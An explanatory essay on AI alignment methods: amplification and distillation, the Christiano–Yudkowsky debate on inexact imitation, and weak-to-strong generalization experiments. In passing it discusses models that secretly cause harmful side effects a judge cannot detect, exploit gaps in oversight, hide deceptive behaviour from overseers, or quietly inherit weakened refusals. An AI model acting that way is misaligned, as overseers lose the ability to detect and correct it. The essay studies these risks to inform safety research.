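In *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models*, Sunkaraneni, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) replace the simple vote with comparisons between pairs of answers. They prove that a judge only slightly better than chance can become reliable through repetition, provided its errors are independent. In tests with real programming problems, GPT-5.4 nano solved 67.0% on a single attempt. When it made eight attempts at each problem, their method selected a correct one for 76.4% of the problems. No selection method could have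 exceeded 79.0%, because all eight attempts were wrong on the remaining problems.

### Errors that all copies share

The majority formula assumes that copies fail independently, but copies of one model share any mistake in its weights. If all three misclassify sincere but excessive praise, the majority vote gives the wrong answer.

The table repeats the example above and adds a chain in which every error is shared. It assumes that later models copy all earlier mistakes and that each distillation adds mistakes on new questions.

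| Round | Failure rate, independent errors | Failure rate, shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.100 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.048 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 0.027 | 0.14 |
| 3 | 0.022 | 0.16 |
| 10 | 0.021 | 0.30 |

Real errors fall between these two columns. Suppose all copies fail on 4% of questions and each copy fails at random on 6.25% of the rest, again a total of 10%. A vote of three lowers the failure rate to 5.1%, but adding more copies can't lower it below 4%. Voting raises the failure rate on questions that copies usually get wrong. If each copy is wrong 70% of the time, the majority in a vote of three is wrong 78% of the time.

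Christiano distinguishes random failures from shared ones in *universality and security amplification*. A copy might by chance behave destructively on one day in a million, and a large group can outvote it. But a situation that misleads one copy may mislead all of them. Christiano calls making such situations harder to find *security amplification*.

Developers can make errors less alike by training several students separately, with different data and different starting weights. This reduces the errors that arise in distillation, but not the errors that all the students learned from the same teacher or from H.

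### The dispute over inexact imitation

In 2018, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, set out objections to Christiano's approach, and Christiano answered them point by point. One objection was that a system made of well-meaning people need not be well-meaning. Yudkowsky argued that if thousands of good people each carry out one small step of a computation, and none of them understands the whole, their goodness has no influence on the result.

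Christiano agreed that good parts don't guarantee a good whole. His plan was to start with weak agents that do no harmful optimisation, meaning they don't search for ways to reach a goal people don't want, and to combine them without introducing such a search. He saw the disagreement as being about whether people can split up difficult thinking, and hoped experiments would settle it.

The other main objection was about link error. Yudkowsky accepted that a perfect imitation of a trustworthy person would be trustworthy, but asked how fast that guarantee weakens as the imitation gets worse. He argued that the answer depends on the kind of error. An imitation that acted like a slightly less intelligent Christiano would probably still be safe, but one that merely seems human to a human judge could have any harmful property the judge cannot detect. Yudkowsky compared this to a program that solves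 a Rubik's Cube while secretly using the computer's memory to send phone signals. A tester can easily check that the program solves the puzzle, but would find it hard to check that it does nothing else.

Average error is a poor guide here. A copy that differs from a person on one question in 10,000 has a tiny link error, but those questions may be the ones it answers when helping to decide whether a successor is safe.

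Christiano replied that perfect imitation was implausible and that the plan didn't rely on it. A more capable overseer, with access to the new model's internal workings, would look for harmful side effects, and other methods would search for situations where the model fails badly. The aim was a system where "being a lot dumber doesn't break alignment". Christiano conceded that the approach would probably fail if either kind of check proved impossible.

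Christiano hopes that copies which honestly try to help will notice and correct each other's mistakes, so that errors in their motives shrink even while errors in their answers persist. Yudkowsky expects some small errors to grow, because a powerful model can exploit whatever its overseers miss. Neither proposed a measurement that would show who is right.

Later assessments have not settled this. *Problems with Amplification/Distillation* raises no major objection to the distillation step. It treats the step's success as an empirical question and notes only that small errors may be added. Hubinger examines a version in which a human and copies of the current model inspect the new model each time the training target changes. This makes the overseer at least as capable as the target. But the new model could still become more capable than its target if it finds a shorter way to the same answers,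 and a deceptive model might hide from even a stronger overseer.

Later experiments support part of Yudkowsky's concern. The owl experiments showed that a student can pick up a trait from data in which people find no sign of it, and the self-distillation loop that weakened refusals began with harmless answers. Neither involved a person working with copies of a model, so they don't show that H would miss such changes.

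### Weak supervisors and strong students

Burns and colleagues, then at OpenAI, studied a related problem in 2023. People will eventually have to supervise models more capable than themselves, so the team let a weak model play the part of the person. They trained a small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and trained a much larger model on those labels. To measure success, they used the *performance gap recovered*:

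$$\text{PGR}=\frac{\text{student}-\text{supervisor}}{\text{ceiling}-\text{supervisor}}$$

The ceiling is the larger model's score after training on correct labels. If the supervisor scores 60%, the student scores 75% and the ceiling is 90%, the student has recovered half the gap.

Students almost always outperformed their supervisors. On 22 language tasks, they recovered more than 20% of the gap even when the supervisor was very weak, and the largest students often recovered over 50%. But students usually recovered only about 10% on the task closest to passing on human judgement, which was predicting which of two ChatGPT replies people would prefer.

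The team also tested a chain in which the weakest model's labels passed through two models of intermediate size, instead of training the largest model on them directly. This clearly improved the final student on chess puzzles, but it helped only slightly on language tasks and not at all on human preferences. This fits the earlier results on distillation, in which an intermediate model helped when a single step was too large. In chess, students recovered less of the gap as they got larger, so smaller steps could help. The other two tasks did not show this decline.

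Students copied some of their supervisors' mistakes. When the student was much stronger than its supervisor, its accuracy often rose and then fell during the first pass through the data. On the language tasks, stopping at the peak would have recovered another 15 percentage points of the performance gap, but finding the peak requires correct labels. Larger students copied fewer mistakes than smaller ones. Adding a training objective that rewarded students for keeping their own confident answers reduced copying further. With the weakest supervisor and the strongest student, it raised the median share of the performance gap recovered on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%.

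These results come from models that are now several generations old. Burns and colleagues also give two reasons the test may have been too easy. The large models had already been trained on a great deal of good human work, so the weak labels only had to bring out what they had learned. Large models may also have trouble imitating a small model's errors, whereas future models will be able to predict human errors very well.

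### Which mistakes a student copies

Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, give an exact answer for a simple kind of student, which learns the closest match to its supervisor's labels that it can represent. Divide the supervisor's squared error into a part that the student can represent, $E_{\text{in}}$, and a part that it can't, $E_{\text{out}}$. Then

$$\text{supervisor's error}=E_{\text{in}}+E_{\text{out}},\qquad \text{student's error}=A+E_{\text{in}}$$

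where A is the error the student would have even with perfect labels. The student copies $E_{\text{in}}$ in full and filters out $E_{\text{out}}$, so it beats its supervisor if $E_{\text{out}}$ is larger than A.

Li and Cai describe two cases in which the supervisors have the same average squared error of 5, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other. This would happen, for example, if A were 2 and the student copied an error of 1 in the first case and 4 in the second. A supervisor's accuracy therefore does not determine how well it teaches. The theory also explains why Burns and colleagues' second concern matters, because we should not expect a model that can represent human biases accurately to filter them out.

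Agreement among supervisors doesn't solve this, because comparing them reveals where they differ but not the errors they share. Li and Cai construct two situations that require opposite choices of supervisor but can't be told apart without correct labels, even with unlimited data. A limited number of correct labels can show which choice is right. Voting among copies has the same weakness and the same remedy, which is information from outside the group.

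Other theories agree that students do not automatically correct bias. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) proves, within its own framework, that training on biased labels does not lead to the right answer, and reports a test in which GPT-3.5-Turbo learned no mathematical reasoning from weak models. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) warns against training for too long, as the student then fits its supervisor's mistakes. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) discusses a bound of the form

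$$\text{student's error}\le\text{supervisor's error}-(\text{disagreement}-\epsilon)$$

A student that always agrees with its supervisor performs no better than the supervisor. If they disagree, the student is guaranteed to perform better only when the amount of disagreement exceeds the remainder ε, which may be large.

Researchers still differ on why students improve on their teachers. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) lists three existing explanations: the student has more capacity than the teacher, its training penalises complexity more, or its training stops before it has absorbed the teacher's errors. Which explanation is right matters for a chain of models. If it is early stopping, for instance, a later model that trains longer could copy mistakes that earlier ones avoided.

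Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) provide the most direct recent evidence on chains in *Trust Functions*. They trained a small network to predict whether a teacher's answer is correct from the teacher's internal vectors, then trained a student on only the answers the network scored highest. On general knowledge questions, a teacher with one billion parameters scored 43.1%. A student with 13 billion parameters scored 73.8% before training, 74.7% after training on randomly chosen answers from the teacher, 80.9% after training on the filtered answers, and 81.2% after training on correct answers.

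They then built a chain in which each trained student became the teacher of a larger one, and the filter again selected which answers to pass on. The gains compounded with each step, and the chain worked better than training large students directly on the weakest model's answers, probably because each model passed on fewer mistakes and so made the next one a better teacher.

The filter has to learn from correct labels, but these can come from different questions in the same format. Uzunoğlu and colleagues used an existing collection of general knowledge questions to filter answers to new ones. The filter worked less well when the format changed, for instance from multiple-choice questions to chess. In chess, anyone can also check the result against the best move. For a concept like flattery, the filter would have to learn from replies that people can judge and then score replies that they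 can't, and the labels would fit both the merit rule and the rater rule.
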